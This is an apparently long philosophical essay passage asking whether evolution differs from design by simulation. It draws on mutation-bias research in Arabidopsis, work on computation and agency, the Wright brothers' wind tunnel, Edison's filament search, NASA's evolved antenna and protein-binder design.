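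This is closer to simulation than anything in the work on development. An organism that tries out an arrangement in effect tests how well a genome with that arrangement built in would do, perhaps before any such genome has existed. The result then affects which genes spread. But the organism running the tests has already been born, and no process uses the results to decide which genomes to produce next. Its offspring inherit the same question marks rather than the arrangement it found.

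The model also makes learning easier than it is for real animals. They seldom recognise a perfect solution the moment they find it, and a trial can injure them. Learning can also slow evolution by hiding genetic differences from selection, as it did with the model's last question marks.

### Are mutations ever directed?

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms learned without altering their genes. Evolution would have a more direct substitute for foresight if useful mutations arose more often because they were useful. The classic evidence against this comes from Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who in 1943 grew separate cultures of bacteria and exposed them to a virus. If the virus had caused resistance mutations, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none and some had a great many, as expected if the mutations arose by chance before the virus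 was added and the bacteria that mutated early had time to multiply.

*Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Monroe, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) reported a subtler bias in a small weed that geneticists use as a model plant. Mutations were 58 per cent less frequent inside genes than in the DNA nearby. They were also 37 per cent less frequent in essential genes, although the abstract gives the reduction as two-thirds. Monroe and colleagues attributed the pattern to chemical tags on the proteins that package DNA. These tags could attract repair machinery to important genes.

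Critics soon questioned the data. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Is the Mutation Rate Lower in Genomic Regions of Stronger Selective Constraints?*, found no such pattern in yeast or humans. They also noted that Monroe's team had counted 773,141 mutations in one set of plant samples where the original researchers had found 17. Monroe's team later acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2023) that its software had read half of that dataset twice, which let many errors through. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, could confirm only 160 of 4,322 mutations from another part of the study. Sequencing machines often misread letters next to a long run of the same letter, and simulated errors of this kind reproduced the apparent dip in the mutation rate inside genes. In the best data, essential genes did not have a lower mutation rate.

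Monroe's team had also used variation in wild plants as evidence. In *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022), Charlesworth and Jensen showed that ordinary selection against harmful mutations could explain that variation without any difference in mutation rates.

In *Reply to: Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) combined more than 10,000 inherited mutations from several experiments, which are easier to identify than mutations in single leaves. They again found lower mutation rates inside genes and in essential genes. The dip inside genes disappeared in plants lacking a particular repair protein, and misread DNA letters alone would not explain that. They argued that Wang and colleagues had used too few mutations to detect a difference between classes of gene.

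Waneka, Pate and colleagues (2024), including Monroe, accept in *Exploring the Relationship Between Gene Expression and Low-Frequency Somatic Mutations in Arabidopsis* that the method behind the leaf data appears to have been inaccurate. Using far more accurate sequencing, they found only seven mutations in six samples of normal plants, too few to reveal any pattern.

Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. Heinrich-Mora and Feldman (2026), in *Mutation Rate Variation Across Genomic Regions in Arabidopsis thaliana*, found that, among essential genes, those with tags typical of active genes had lower mutation rates. But Meyer and Schmitz (2026), in *Mutational consequences of perturbing DNA repair and chromatin state in Arabidopsis*, found that only one of six mutants with altered packaging proteins or tags had a different mutation rate. They found just one repair pathway that specifically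 favours genes. It follows the machinery that reads genes, so it would protect a gene that is read often whether or not the plant could live without that gene. In humans, Barroso and Ragsdale (2026), in *Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?*, found higher estimated mutation rates in protein-coding genes than in neutral DNA, and lower rates in conserved stretches outside genes. They warn that both results could come from the way researchers estimate the rates.

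The claim that mutation rates are lower inside this plant's genes now looks fairly well supported. It is less certain that they are lower still in essential genes, and the evidence from yeast and humans gives no reason to expect a general rule. It would also be hard for selection to adjust the mutation rate of a single gene, because the benefit is tiny and goes only to descendants. Monroe's team replied that a tag shared by many genes would bring a larger benefit. Liu and Zhang point out that the tags could also lower mutation rates as a by-product of some other function.

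Even if Monroe's team is right that essential genes mutate less often, the mutations are not directed toward what the plant needs. Suppose half of a plant's mutations fall in essential genes, where 90 per cent of them do harm, and half fall elsewhere, where 10 per cent do. Cutting the rate in essential genes by 37 per cent lowers the harmful share of all mutations from 50 to 41 per cent. But a plant that needs a change in an essential gene has to wait longer for it, because better repair removes useful mutations there along with harmful ones.

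Bacteria offer a better example of directed change. Many have a defence called CRISPR, which cuts a piece of DNA from an invading virus and stores it in the bacterium's genome. The cell and its descendants use the stored piece to recognise and destroy the virus. Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf argued in *Is Evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* (2009) that this process is genuinely Lamarckian, because the virus causes the change that protects against it. Undirected mutation and selection presumably produced the machinery, but the changes it now makes are guided. The bacterium still tests nothing in advance. It responds to a virus it has already met, and the stored DNA is useful if that virus comes back.

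### Good bets and scored candidates

Evolved development also relies on the future resembling the past. In simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues, thousands of bodies were possible at the start, and the best networks made eight of them likely (the paper does not count the exact opposites of those eight). Development had therefore removed most of the useless candidates before selection acted. But when the environment favored a particular one of the eight, development had no influence on which of them appeared, so the favored one still had to arise by chance mutation.

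Stein and Lipton could use these networks as a better example of biased evolution than their half-wing, since the networks tend to produce useful bodies as long as past and future environments have the same structure. Kronfeldner could still reply that today's environment does not influence today's variants. Both points would be right, so "undirected" is too strong for the bodies that such a network produces, even when it accurately describes the mutations in its genes.

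It is easier to decide whether anything has been simulated. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for a food that had become disgusting, without having to learn from new presses. A similar test for evolved development would be to make tails a handicap. An engineer who hears about the change can drop the designs with tails before building any. The evolved network keeps producing tails until enough insects have died because of them, much like the rats that kept pressing out of habit. It contains information about which parts go together, but we can't give it a new condition and get back a new estimate of how well a body would do.

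Some organisms respond to cues about their surroundings before selection acts. Water fleas grow protective spines or helmets when the water carries chemical traces of a predator. The simulations in *How to fit in* (2020) suggest that such responses can extend to situations no ancestor met. In some cases, cells that evolved under some combinations of signals could respond correctly to the rest. But a water flea that detects a predator grows a helmet without first estimating how it would fare with and without one, so its response is more like the locksmith choosing a key than testing one in a copy of the lock.

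The distinction is hardest to apply when candidates are tested while only partly built. Many plants and animals start more embryos than they can raise, and some of these stop developing early or lose the mother's support. The biologist Stephen Stearns proposed in 1987 that parents may benefit from this surplus, because early failure can remove offspring that would have done badly later, after they had used far more of the parents' resources. An embryo's early growth is then evidence about an adult that does not yet exist, much as a bull's DNA is evidence about his daughters' milk. The candidate gets something like a score before it has to work in the outside world. But this is more like testing a half-finished prototype than simulating a design, because the embryo already contains the genome under test, and nothing in its early growth shows how it would do in a drought or against a new predator.

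## Is the difference in the processes or in how we describe them?

An embryo that stops developing early is hard to classify because it is both a candidate and a sample of what the candidate would have become. Plant breeding raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. Suppose a breeder crosses two potato varieties, sows the seed and grows a thousand seedlings in a trial plot, each with different genes. In autumn she weighs the tubers and keeps the best plant. She then multiplies it from its tubers, and farmers across the region grow it as a new variety. (Real breeders run trials for several years, but one season is enough here.)

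The plot resembles natural selection in that the seedlings are real plants and the breeder discards 999 of them. It also resembles an engineer's model, because the seedlings stand in for a crop that doesn't exist yet, on farms the breeder may never visit. If both descriptions fit the same potatoes, perhaps evolution and design differ only in how we describe them. One can argue for this from the physical nature of thought, from the way lineages outlive organisms, or from the choice of what to call a candidate.

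### Thoughts are physical events too

When a chess player considers forty moves and plays one, forty patterns of activity occur in the brain, and one of them leads the arm to move. All forty are as physically real as a wolf. So thinking also generates candidates and selects among them, and the candidates are brain states. One of Wentworth's readers had made this point about models in general. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made it about minds, writing that intelligence still uses an evolutionary search, only "internalized and approximate". In this account, the brain considers many routes through a compressed picture of reality, and people write down and build the most promising.

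The argument switches candidates, from the moves that have to win the game to the player's thoughts about those moves. We can treat the thoughts as candidates, but then we have to explain why the surviving ones so often lead to good moves. A thought survives because the player expects the move to work, and that expectation is a good guide only if the player has the position and the rules right. We don't need a similar explanation for why a long-legged wolf survives. Its legs help it catch deer, whether or not they resemble anything else.

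Anyone who calls a search "approximate" already concedes this, because a search can be approximate only if there is something for it to approximate, and a mutation in a wolf doesn't approximate anything.

### Every wolf as a trial run

The opposite argument is that evolution can be described as simulation. A wolf lives for a few years and its lineage may last for a million, so each wolf could count as a trial run for the lineage. When a short-legged wolf dies, the population loses little, much as a workshop loses little when one prototype fails.

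The arithmetic fits this surprisingly well. In the wolf example, each generation multiplies the ratio of long-leg copies to ordinary ones by 1.05.

A statistician who weighs two hypotheses uses a rule of the same form, known as Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence)

A statistician who starts out 1 per cent confident in a hypothesis, and receives pieces of evidence that each favour it by a factor of 1.05, passes 50 per cent confidence after about 94 pieces. The long-leg gene passes 50 per cent of all copies after the same number of generations. The population therefore looks like a reasoner gradually becoming convinced of the value of long legs.

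But the statistician's odds are about something else, such as whether a coin is biased, and they are misleading if the coin turns out to be fair. The ratio of gene copies isn't about anything beyond the copies themselves. In the trial plot, the breeder weighs tubers to judge how well a variety will feed the region, and the weights can mislead him. When a wolf raises six pups, the pups are the growth of its lineage rather than evidence of that growth.

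A defender could reply that the lineage's fate over the next thousand years is a separate event, and that this year's pups may be a poor guide to it. Long legs might spread for centuries and then ruin the wolves when the deer disappear. That is true, but a warm March can also be a poor guide to April, and that doesn't make March a simulation of April. One event is a trial of another only if some process uses it because of what it indicates about the other. The breeder uses her plot this way, and if she learns that yields there have no connection with yields on farms, she stops choosing plants by them. Natural selection continues to favour the wolves that leave the most offspring, even if those offspring are heading for extinction.

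### What counts as the candidate

The choice of candidate causes more trouble, because it changes how we classify the same breeding process. If the breeder's candidate is a seedling, she grew a thousand candidates and kept one, which is generate and select. If her candidate is a variety growing on farms, she tested a thousand candidates using seedlings as stand-ins and produced only the winner, which is simulate then select.

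A similar ambiguity affects explanations of history. The forum post *Intelligence or Evolution?* compares two explanations of how the future might turn out: somebody wanted that outcome, or selective forces favoured it. The post grants that both can be good explanations of the same event at different scales, but separates them by asking whether anyone was trying to produce the outcome. One reader described a case this question doesn't settle, in which some people want a thing to happen, others want to prevent it, and it happens. The first group got what it wanted, but it is equally true that some impersonal process selected the winning side. Another comment suggested that if the first group consistently got whatever it wanted, the result would look much more like intelligence. This test is better because it considers cases other than the one that happened.

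The breeder's intention alone would not determine whether breeding is more like evolution or design. A boatbuilder also intends to build a good boat, but may still test each new hull by taking it to sea.

In reply to the argument about candidates, we do have to choose a target, but that choice doesn't determine the answer. A train may be moving relative to the platform but not relative to a passenger's seat, and both answers are matters of fact. Similarly, the trial plot is a simulation relative to the crop on farms and an ordinary test relative to the plants in the plot. The answer would be arbitrary only if we could give either one for the same target. Kronfeldner found a similar situation in the dispute over blind variation, where both sides accepted the main facts but divided the same scale at different points.

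### Can anything be a simulation of anything?

This reply assumes that once we have chosen a target, there is a fact about whether one thing stands in for another. Hilary Putnam and John Searle gave arguments about computers and minds that threaten this assumption. If their arguments succeed, they also imply that a rock simulates a bridge whenever someone chooses to describe it that way.

Putnam published his argument in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets it out step by step. The argument compares a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we label its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its states during the other minutes "B", the rock has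 gone through ABABABA, just as the machine does. With other labels, the rock could match one run of a program for testing bridges.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. His deeper point was that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. On the textbook definition, however, anything is a computer if somebody can assign 0s and 1s to its states.

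Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels reproduce only a trace, the record of a single run, which is not enough to show that the rock runs the program. If the rock were running the two-state machine, any A state would lead to a B state, however the rock had reached it. But slightly different conditions at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state with no label. A rock running a more complicated program would also need the right transitions for states that never came up during those seven minutes.

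A trace is of little use to a designer, who wants to know what would happen with a heavier lorry or a thinner girder. The rock can't be used to find this out, because somebody has to run the real program first to know how to label the rock.

But Chalmers had to repair his own definition several times. He found that any object containing a clock and a dial satisfies it for every machine without inputs. Allowing inputs helped, but not enough. Suppose one device outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. With a dial and a record of its inputs added, the first counts as the second. Chalmers therefore required a computer's internal state to have several parts in separate places, each of which changes in the right way when the others do. Even this lets in some false cases, but they are absurdly large. One with three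 parts would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps. He left open the problem of how to exclude them.

Mark Bishop answered him in 2002 in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Bishop defends the weaker claim that every open physical system reproduces a program's trace over a limited period, and argues that transitions that never happen cannot affect whether a system is conscious. That may be right, but those transitions do affect whether the system is a simulator. The breeder relies on the fact that the plot would have given a different result if another plant had been the best.

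Searle had foreseen a reply like Chalmers's. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation, with causal relations between the states, would probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but he still held that a physical state is computational only because somebody gives it that role. Chalmers allows a weaker kind of dependence on the observer. One object can run several programs at once, and we choose which to talk about, but whether it runs a particular program is an objective question. Shagrir argues that objects running several programs at once are a problem for the theory that running the right program is enough for having a mind. No such problem arises when a trial plot tests both the potatoes and the fertiliser in the same summer.

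Philosophers have not agreed on what makes something a computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the mathematical theory of computation doesn't cover how abstract programs relate to physical things. Kersten (2026), reviewing Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, still treats distinguishing a laptop from a bucket of water as a hard problem.

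The trial plot doesn't depend on the answer, since it contains no symbols to interpret. A seedling predicts the crop because the two have the same genes and react in similar ways to drought and blight. That would be true even if no one had thought of using it this way. In Searle's terms, a stand-in is more like a carburettor than a computer, since it has a function and can fail to perform it.

### Three tests

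If there is a fact about whether something serves as a stand-in, we should be able to test for it using three signs. A stand-in can be wrong about its target. If the world changes and the stand-in does not, the search should keep making the same choices until evidence of the change arrives. The search should also reject some options without building them.

| | Breeder choosing a variety for farms | Chess player choosing a move | Natural selection among wolves |
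|---|---|---|---|
| Can the test be wrong about its target? | Yes. The best plant in a healthy plot may die of blight on farms | Yes. The player may overlook the opponent's reply | No. The number of surviving pups is the result, and estimates nothing |
| What if only the world changes? | Blight reaches the farms but not the plot, and she picks the same plant until she hears about it | Someone moves a piece while the player's eyes are shut, and the player keeps the same plan until they open | The deer disappear, and at once different wolves leave more pups |
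| Are rejected options built? | No. Farmers never grow the other 999 varieties | No. The other 39 moves never reach the board | Yes. The losers were living wolves |

If the breeder only wanted the best plant in the plot, her column would be much like the wolves' column, because she could not misjudge the target by weighing the tubers, and all thousand options would have been real.

In the middle test, we should also change the stand-in while leaving the world alone, because a stone also stays the same when the world changes. If a neighbour secretly waters one corner of the plot, the breeder will probably choose a plant from that corner, although the farms are as dry as before. Adams and Dickinson did something comparable when they changed how rats felt about a food but left the lever as it was. Natural selection has no separate stand-in to change, because nobody can alter which wolves selection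 favours without altering which wolves reproduce best.

None of the tests is enough by itself. The beaver that plastered a loudspeaker with mud passes the first two, because it reacts to the sound of water, which can be a false sign of a leak. It fails the third, since nothing suggests that it considered other repairs and rejected them. Stein and Lipton's half-wing passes only the third. It keeps an arm from being built in its place, but no process has estimated how well the arm would work.

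The tests also have trouble with mixed cases. The player's forty moves never reach the board, but a player who practises the same opening against friends has tried some of them in real games. Whether those games are the target or a rehearsal for a tournament depends on whether the player would sacrifice results in them to do better in the tournament.

### Agents, devices and a mouse on ice

Two groups of AI researchers have tried to define a related distinction formally. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from Dennett's observation that we can describe the same object mechanically or in terms of its goals. They call an object a device if it is best described directly, by how it responds to each input, and an agent if it is best described by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe with Newton's laws than as something that wants to reach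 the ground, because that wish wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a probability. If M_g is the probability that an observer's agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, M_d is the same for the device descriptions, and the observer initially thinks both equally likely, then:

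probability of an agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested the formula on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon.

On a third path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. An observer who allowed for agents that change their goals was nearly certain that the triangle was an agent. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have judged it to be a device. So the result depends on the observer's assumptions, but it isn't arbitrary, because anyone with those assumptions gets the same number.

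However, we can't tell from the formula whether anything was simulated. Orseau and colleagues themselves mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It plays at a high level without searching ahead, and the simplest description of it is still that it wants to win. A triangle that goes straight to a balloon may have compared several routes first, or it may have a stored habit of turning left. Both can produce the same path, and the formula uses only the path.

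Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to considering only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as any plug, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right; otherwise it is on the left. Going right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left finds it 30 per cent of the time. If the experimenter swaps the odds, a mouse that is aware of the swap goes left and keeps its 70 per cent chance, while one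 that isn't still goes right and its chance drops to 30 per cent.

The unaware mouse behaves as the second test predicts for an animal that acts from a model. But Kenton and colleagues allow a mouse to become aware by making many trips and learning from the results, so their definition also covers animals that only repeat what was rewarded. To tell the two apart, we have to know how the mouse learns that the cheese has moved. A mouse that turns left immediately after seeing the experimenter move the cheese has used what it knows about the squares, while one that first needs twenty unrewarded trips to the right may have learned from rewards alone.

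The same problem affects attempts to infer a model from an agent's choices. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm for this, which changes the agent's circumstances and records where its choice switches. Suppose the cheese is certainly on the right, and a smaller piece lies at the mouse's feet. If the mouse sets out for the large piece only when the small one is worth less than three quarters of it, the mouse is acting as if the ice lets it through three times in four. Choices can therefore reveal a model without anyone examining the mouse's brain. But a population of mice that had thousands of generations to adapt to each arrangement might switch at the same point because mice that chose differently had starved. The experimenter would then recover the odds even if no mouse had a model of them.

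Whether something counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Because it doesn't adapt, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a wolf's inherited reflex may not adapt to a change, while the population does, given enough generations. A lineage of wolves can therefore count as an agent, even though it adapts only because some wolves fail.

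Their method also identifies the breeder's target better than asking her does. It stops one quantity from affecting another and checks whether the agent still cares about the first. Suppose the breeder learns that a new farming method makes yields in the plot irrelevant to yields on farms. The plot's yields were only a means if she then ignores them, but a goal in themselves if she still chooses by them, perhaps to win a prize at the county show. The result depends on including the farms in the analysis. Kenton and colleagues point out that if we leave out the real goal, whatever leads to it will look like the goal. However, an observer who leaves out the farms has missed a fact about the breeder, and can discover the mistake by experiment.

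No such experiment can show that a wolf's pups are merely a means to the growth of its lineage in that generation. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing quantities that can vary independently, and these cannot, because that growth consists of the pups.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a case in which a stand-in fails to isolate a system from the world. Some researchers had proposed that a program that recommends content should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on what the model is built from. If its makers use past users' clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, and through it the program's choices. An experimenter therefore has to enforce the condition of "leaving the model alone," and the breeder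 would need to take the same care with her plot if she brought in fresh soil from the farms each spring.

### When two descriptions both work

A description can be useful without being the only true one. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if nobody has thought of that description yet. For example, a rectangle of 900 dots might be printed in rows of ten black, ten white and so on, with a few dots the wrong colour. Giving the rule and a list of the exceptions is much shorter than listing every dot.

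His main example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, people can arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knows the rule could predict everything by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, but one who realises that the computer is playing chess can often guess the next move in a moment. The cells and the chess are both real, so we can agree that thoughts are physical events, and even that they compete, and still claim that some of them are trials of moves.

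Dennett's standard counts against calling each wolf a trial run. Once we know how fast each version of a gene multiplies, adding that the population is simulating its own future makes no prediction shorter or better. Calling the breeder's plot a simulation does help, because it lets us predict behavior that nobody could work out from her nerve cells. She will water the plot less if farmers expect drought, and she will lose interest in it if someone shows that its soil is unlike theirs.

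But Dennett also thinks that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that makes fewer. Both get rich, and they disagree about which parts of the series are noise. Dennett says the choice of pattern in such a case is up to the observer. McAllister raises the related worry that data contain many patterns and we need some way to tell which correspond to anything in the world.

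The two descriptions of the breeder usually lead to different predictions in some circumstances. Someone who says the breeder is merely keeping the heaviest plant and someone who says she is testing a crop will predict the same behavior in an ordinary year. If news of blight arrives before the harvest, their predictions will differ, and the second person will be right.

A farmer who saves some of his potatoes to plant the next year is a closer case. He has no trial plot, so any evidence about what to plant comes from the same plants that feed his family. If he saves tubers from the best plants, and picks different ones when he hears that next summer will be wet, he is using this year's field as a stand-in for next year's. If he eats what he needs and plants whatever is left in the shed, the forecast doesn't affect what he plants. Varieties that leave more tubers will still spread through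 his field, but in the same way that long legs spread among wolves.

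## How much of real engineering is simulation, and how much is building and testing?

Most engineers can make mistakes on paper, on a computer or in a wind tunnel before a design goes into use. How much they can learn this way depends on the problem. The Wright brothers designed their propellers by calculation, whereas Thomas Edison's laboratory found a good lamp filament largely by building and testing lamps.

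### Vincenti's vicarious tests

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who later wrote about the history of his field, studied this mixture in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He used cases from aviation to argue that engineers produce their own knowledge and don't just apply what scientists discover. To explain how, he borrowed Campbell's scheme of variation and selection. Engineers vary a design and select among the versions. Because an aeroplane is expensive and can kill its pilot, much of this selection is vicarious, with calculations or wind-tunnel models taking the place of flight.

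Vincenti also kept Campbell's word "blind", but in a weak sense. McCarty (2003), in *the blind man's knowing*, reports that Vincenti used it for variation that is poorly guided but not random. The engineer, in this sense, is like a blind man who walks down an unfamiliar street with a purpose and learns from the taps of his cane. This sense is close to what Kronfeldner calls unjustified variation, so Vincenti's use of the word doesn't show that engineers' ideas arise as mutations do. His account is more informative about how engineers test ideas than about where the ideas come from.

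Two vicarious tests of the same design can disagree. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes a case from the late 1940s. According to a new theory, a triangular wing would have much less drag at about one and a half times the speed of sound if its ridge, the thickest part, lay near the front. Vincenti ran one of the first American supersonic wind tunnels large enough to test this, and his team built one wing with the ridge a fifth of the way back and another with it halfway back. The wing with the forward ridge had more drag in the tunnel.

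The theory left out friction. Vincenti's team coated both wings with a glycerine mixture that dries faster where the air is turbulent. Air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the wing with the ridge halfway back, but over only a quarter of the wing with the ridge further forward. The forward ridge reduced the drag due to pressure, as the theory predicted, but the same change in pressure made the air turbulent and so increased friction. A designer who trusted the theory would have picked the worse wing. The team found this in a wind tunnel without building an aeroplane, although the tunnel also only approximated real flight, with models just six inches across.

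### Two hundred wings in a box

Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had already died testing gliders when the Wright brothers took up gliding. The brothers designed their first gliders from published tables of air pressure. They gave the 1901 glider almost twice the wing area of the 1900 one, but NASA reports that, by the brothers' own measurements, it produced only a third of the lift they had calculated. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers recall that they eventually threw out the existing data and relied on their own.

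They got their data from a wooden box six feet long and 16 inches square, with a fan that blew air through it at about 25 miles an hour. Inside, they mounted small metal wings on balances that measured lift and drag. Accounts differ on how many wings they tried. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* puts the number at more than 200 in about two months, while NASA says they tested between 100 and 200 quickly and then about 30 in detail. The brothers wrote that they tabulated measurements for nearly 50, taken every two and a half degrees from 0 to 45. By any of these counts, they tested far more wings than they could have flown, since they had built only two gliders in two years.

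The results led the brothers to give their next glider longer, narrower wings with a shallower curve. According to the National Park Service's *Glider Experiments, 1902*, the wingspan grew from 22 feet to 32 while the area stayed about the same, so the wings were about six times as long as they were wide, instead of three. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the brothers found that Lilienthal's published tables, which they had blamed for the missing lift, were largely correct. The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, an older constant used to calculate the force of the wind.

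The brothers measured more pressure on a square plate tilted at 30 degrees to the wind than on one tilted at 45, which seemed so odd that they nearly rejected the result. If it was right, a weathervane made of two plates at an angle of 80 degrees to each other should not point straight into the wind. They built one, and it swung aside as their tables predicted. This was a good check on the tunnel because earlier tables implied the opposite.

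The brothers then made nearly 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902. The new wings worked well, but NASA's *1902 Aircraft Interactive* says that in about one glide in 50 the machine spun out of control as it came out of a slow turn. The cause was a fixed tail, which they had added to cure an earlier problem with turning. Orville thought of replacing it with a movable rudder, and Wilbur suggested linking the rudder to the controls that twisted the wings. The wind tunnel tests could not have revealed the problem, because they used a small wing held still in a steady wind. The National Park Service says the tunnel let the Wrights abandon trial and error in construction, which is fair for the shape of the wings but not for steering.

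The Wright brothers came closest to pure calculation with their propellers. They had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but found that ships' propellers were still poorly understood after a century of use. But a propeller blade is a wing that travels in a spiral, and after months of argument the brothers worked out how to apply their own tables to it. Their first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66 per cent of the power they received into useful work, about a third more than Hiram Maxim or Samuel Langley had achieved.

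### Cork, fishing line and bamboo

Edison knew early on that his filament had to be thin, with a high electrical resistance and a small surface area, but he did not know what to make it from. Platinum was too expensive, and in October 1879 his laboratory turned to cotton thread baked until only carbon was left. One lamp with this kind of filament burned for over 13 hours. The Edison Papers project, which edits his records, says that in the following weeks the staff tried nearly every carbon substance readily available in the laboratory. One day's list of 20 materials included cork, celluloid, coconut shell and fishing line.

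The search continued the next year, and in July 1880 Flammer recorded eight lamps in *Notebook Entry*, with filaments of rye straw, palmetto leaf, bast fibre, paper, and bamboo from the top of a fan. The rye straw broke in the glassblower's house, and the paper broke before anyone could test it. Bamboo was the best material, and Nautilus reports that a filament of Japanese bamboo could last more than 1,200 hours.

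Nobody knows how many materials Edison tried. He later spoke of 6,000 plants, but in 1890 he said 3,000 "theories", and Brandywine Books cites the Edison Papers as saying no one kept count. *Electric lights in England* (2015) mentions an 1884 letter in which his colleague Francis Upton counted 2,774 experiments at the lamp factory, but most or all of those came after the basic patent. The surviving log is firmer evidence for a smaller number. The numbering in the New York Botanical Garden's *Incandescent Lamp Tests 974-1334, 1880*, a transcript of tests on plant filaments, covers 361 lamps.

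Even this search had some guidance. Francis Jehl, an assistant, remembered that Edison noticed the loose rim of a palm-leaf fan, put a piece under his microscope and found the best structure he had yet seen. He had filaments made from it only after that inspection. But a good-looking fibre could still break or burn out, and Edison had no theory for predicting how long a filament from a given plant would glow.

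The cost model helps explain why the Wrights and Edison worked so differently. The Wrights had a cheap simulator that could tell good wings from bad, and flying a bad wing could injure or kill them. Edison had little to help him predict which plants would make good filaments, but a failed filament wasted a bulb and some of his staff's time.

### An antenna that nobody drew

People chose the shapes in the Wrights' tunnel, but the antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission got its shape from random changes. In 2006, Linden, Hornby and colleagues described how they evolved it for three satellites, each about half a metre across.

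Each candidate was a short set of instructions for making a wire, such as going forward a certain distance and then turning by a certain angle. The program altered the instructions at random, and a simulator calculated how the resulting antenna would perform. The score was the product of three penalties: one for signal reflected back instead of sent, one for weak signal in the directions that mattered, and one for uneven signal as the satellite spun. The program kept the antennas with the lowest scores and varied them again.

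Before the search began, the engineers had decided on a wire antenna and fixed the wire's thickness. For the final version they also ruled out branches, because branched wires had been hard to make precisely. Within these limits, they did not tell the program which bends would help. The result looked like a crumpled paper clip, a shape an expert would have been unlikely to draw.

The team then built the winner and tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. The antenna met the requirements and flew on 22 March 2006. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the contractor's conventional ones and 80 per cent for one of each. This is a clearer win for evolution than the rough equality that *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic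 biology* reports. The first evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, and the conventional one about five.

An earlier evolved antenna was in flight tests when the mission's planned orbit changed. The symmetry of its four identical arms left it with no signal directly overhead, where the new orbit required one. Without waiting for a satellite to lose contact, the engineers switched to a single arm, rewrote the scoring and had a new prototype within a month.

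Linden and colleagues used even more simulation for a second antenna, for a communications satellite. They ran about 150 separate searches and then two rounds of refinement, which together allowed up to 25 million simulated tests. Of the 23 designs that reached the last round, one exceeded the specification. Because simulation is "never completely accurate", the team set the target for signal strength slightly above what the mission required. They also checked and adjusted the winning design with more accurate software before building it.

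Like the simulated walking robot, these antennas were designed through changes as undirected as mutations and tested in simulation, and only a handful of candidates were ever built. Edison, by contrast, had some idea of what to look for but had to make the lamps to test them.

### Proteins that a model has already approved

For the antennas, people wrote the simulator from the known physics of radio waves. Protein designers now often use models trained on data. They often design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. In *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* (2022), Longxing Cao and colleagues made and tested at least 15,000 designs for each target, because usually fewer than one in a hundred worked.

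Martin Pacesa and colleagues needed far fewer in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025). Their program, BindCraft, uses AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The network predicts how a trial protein would sit against the target, and the program works backwards through the network to find changes that should improve the fit. A design made this way might score well only because of errors in the network, so the program checks it again with a version of AlphaFold2 trained on single proteins rather than pairs. Between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs tested in the laboratory worked, depending on the target.

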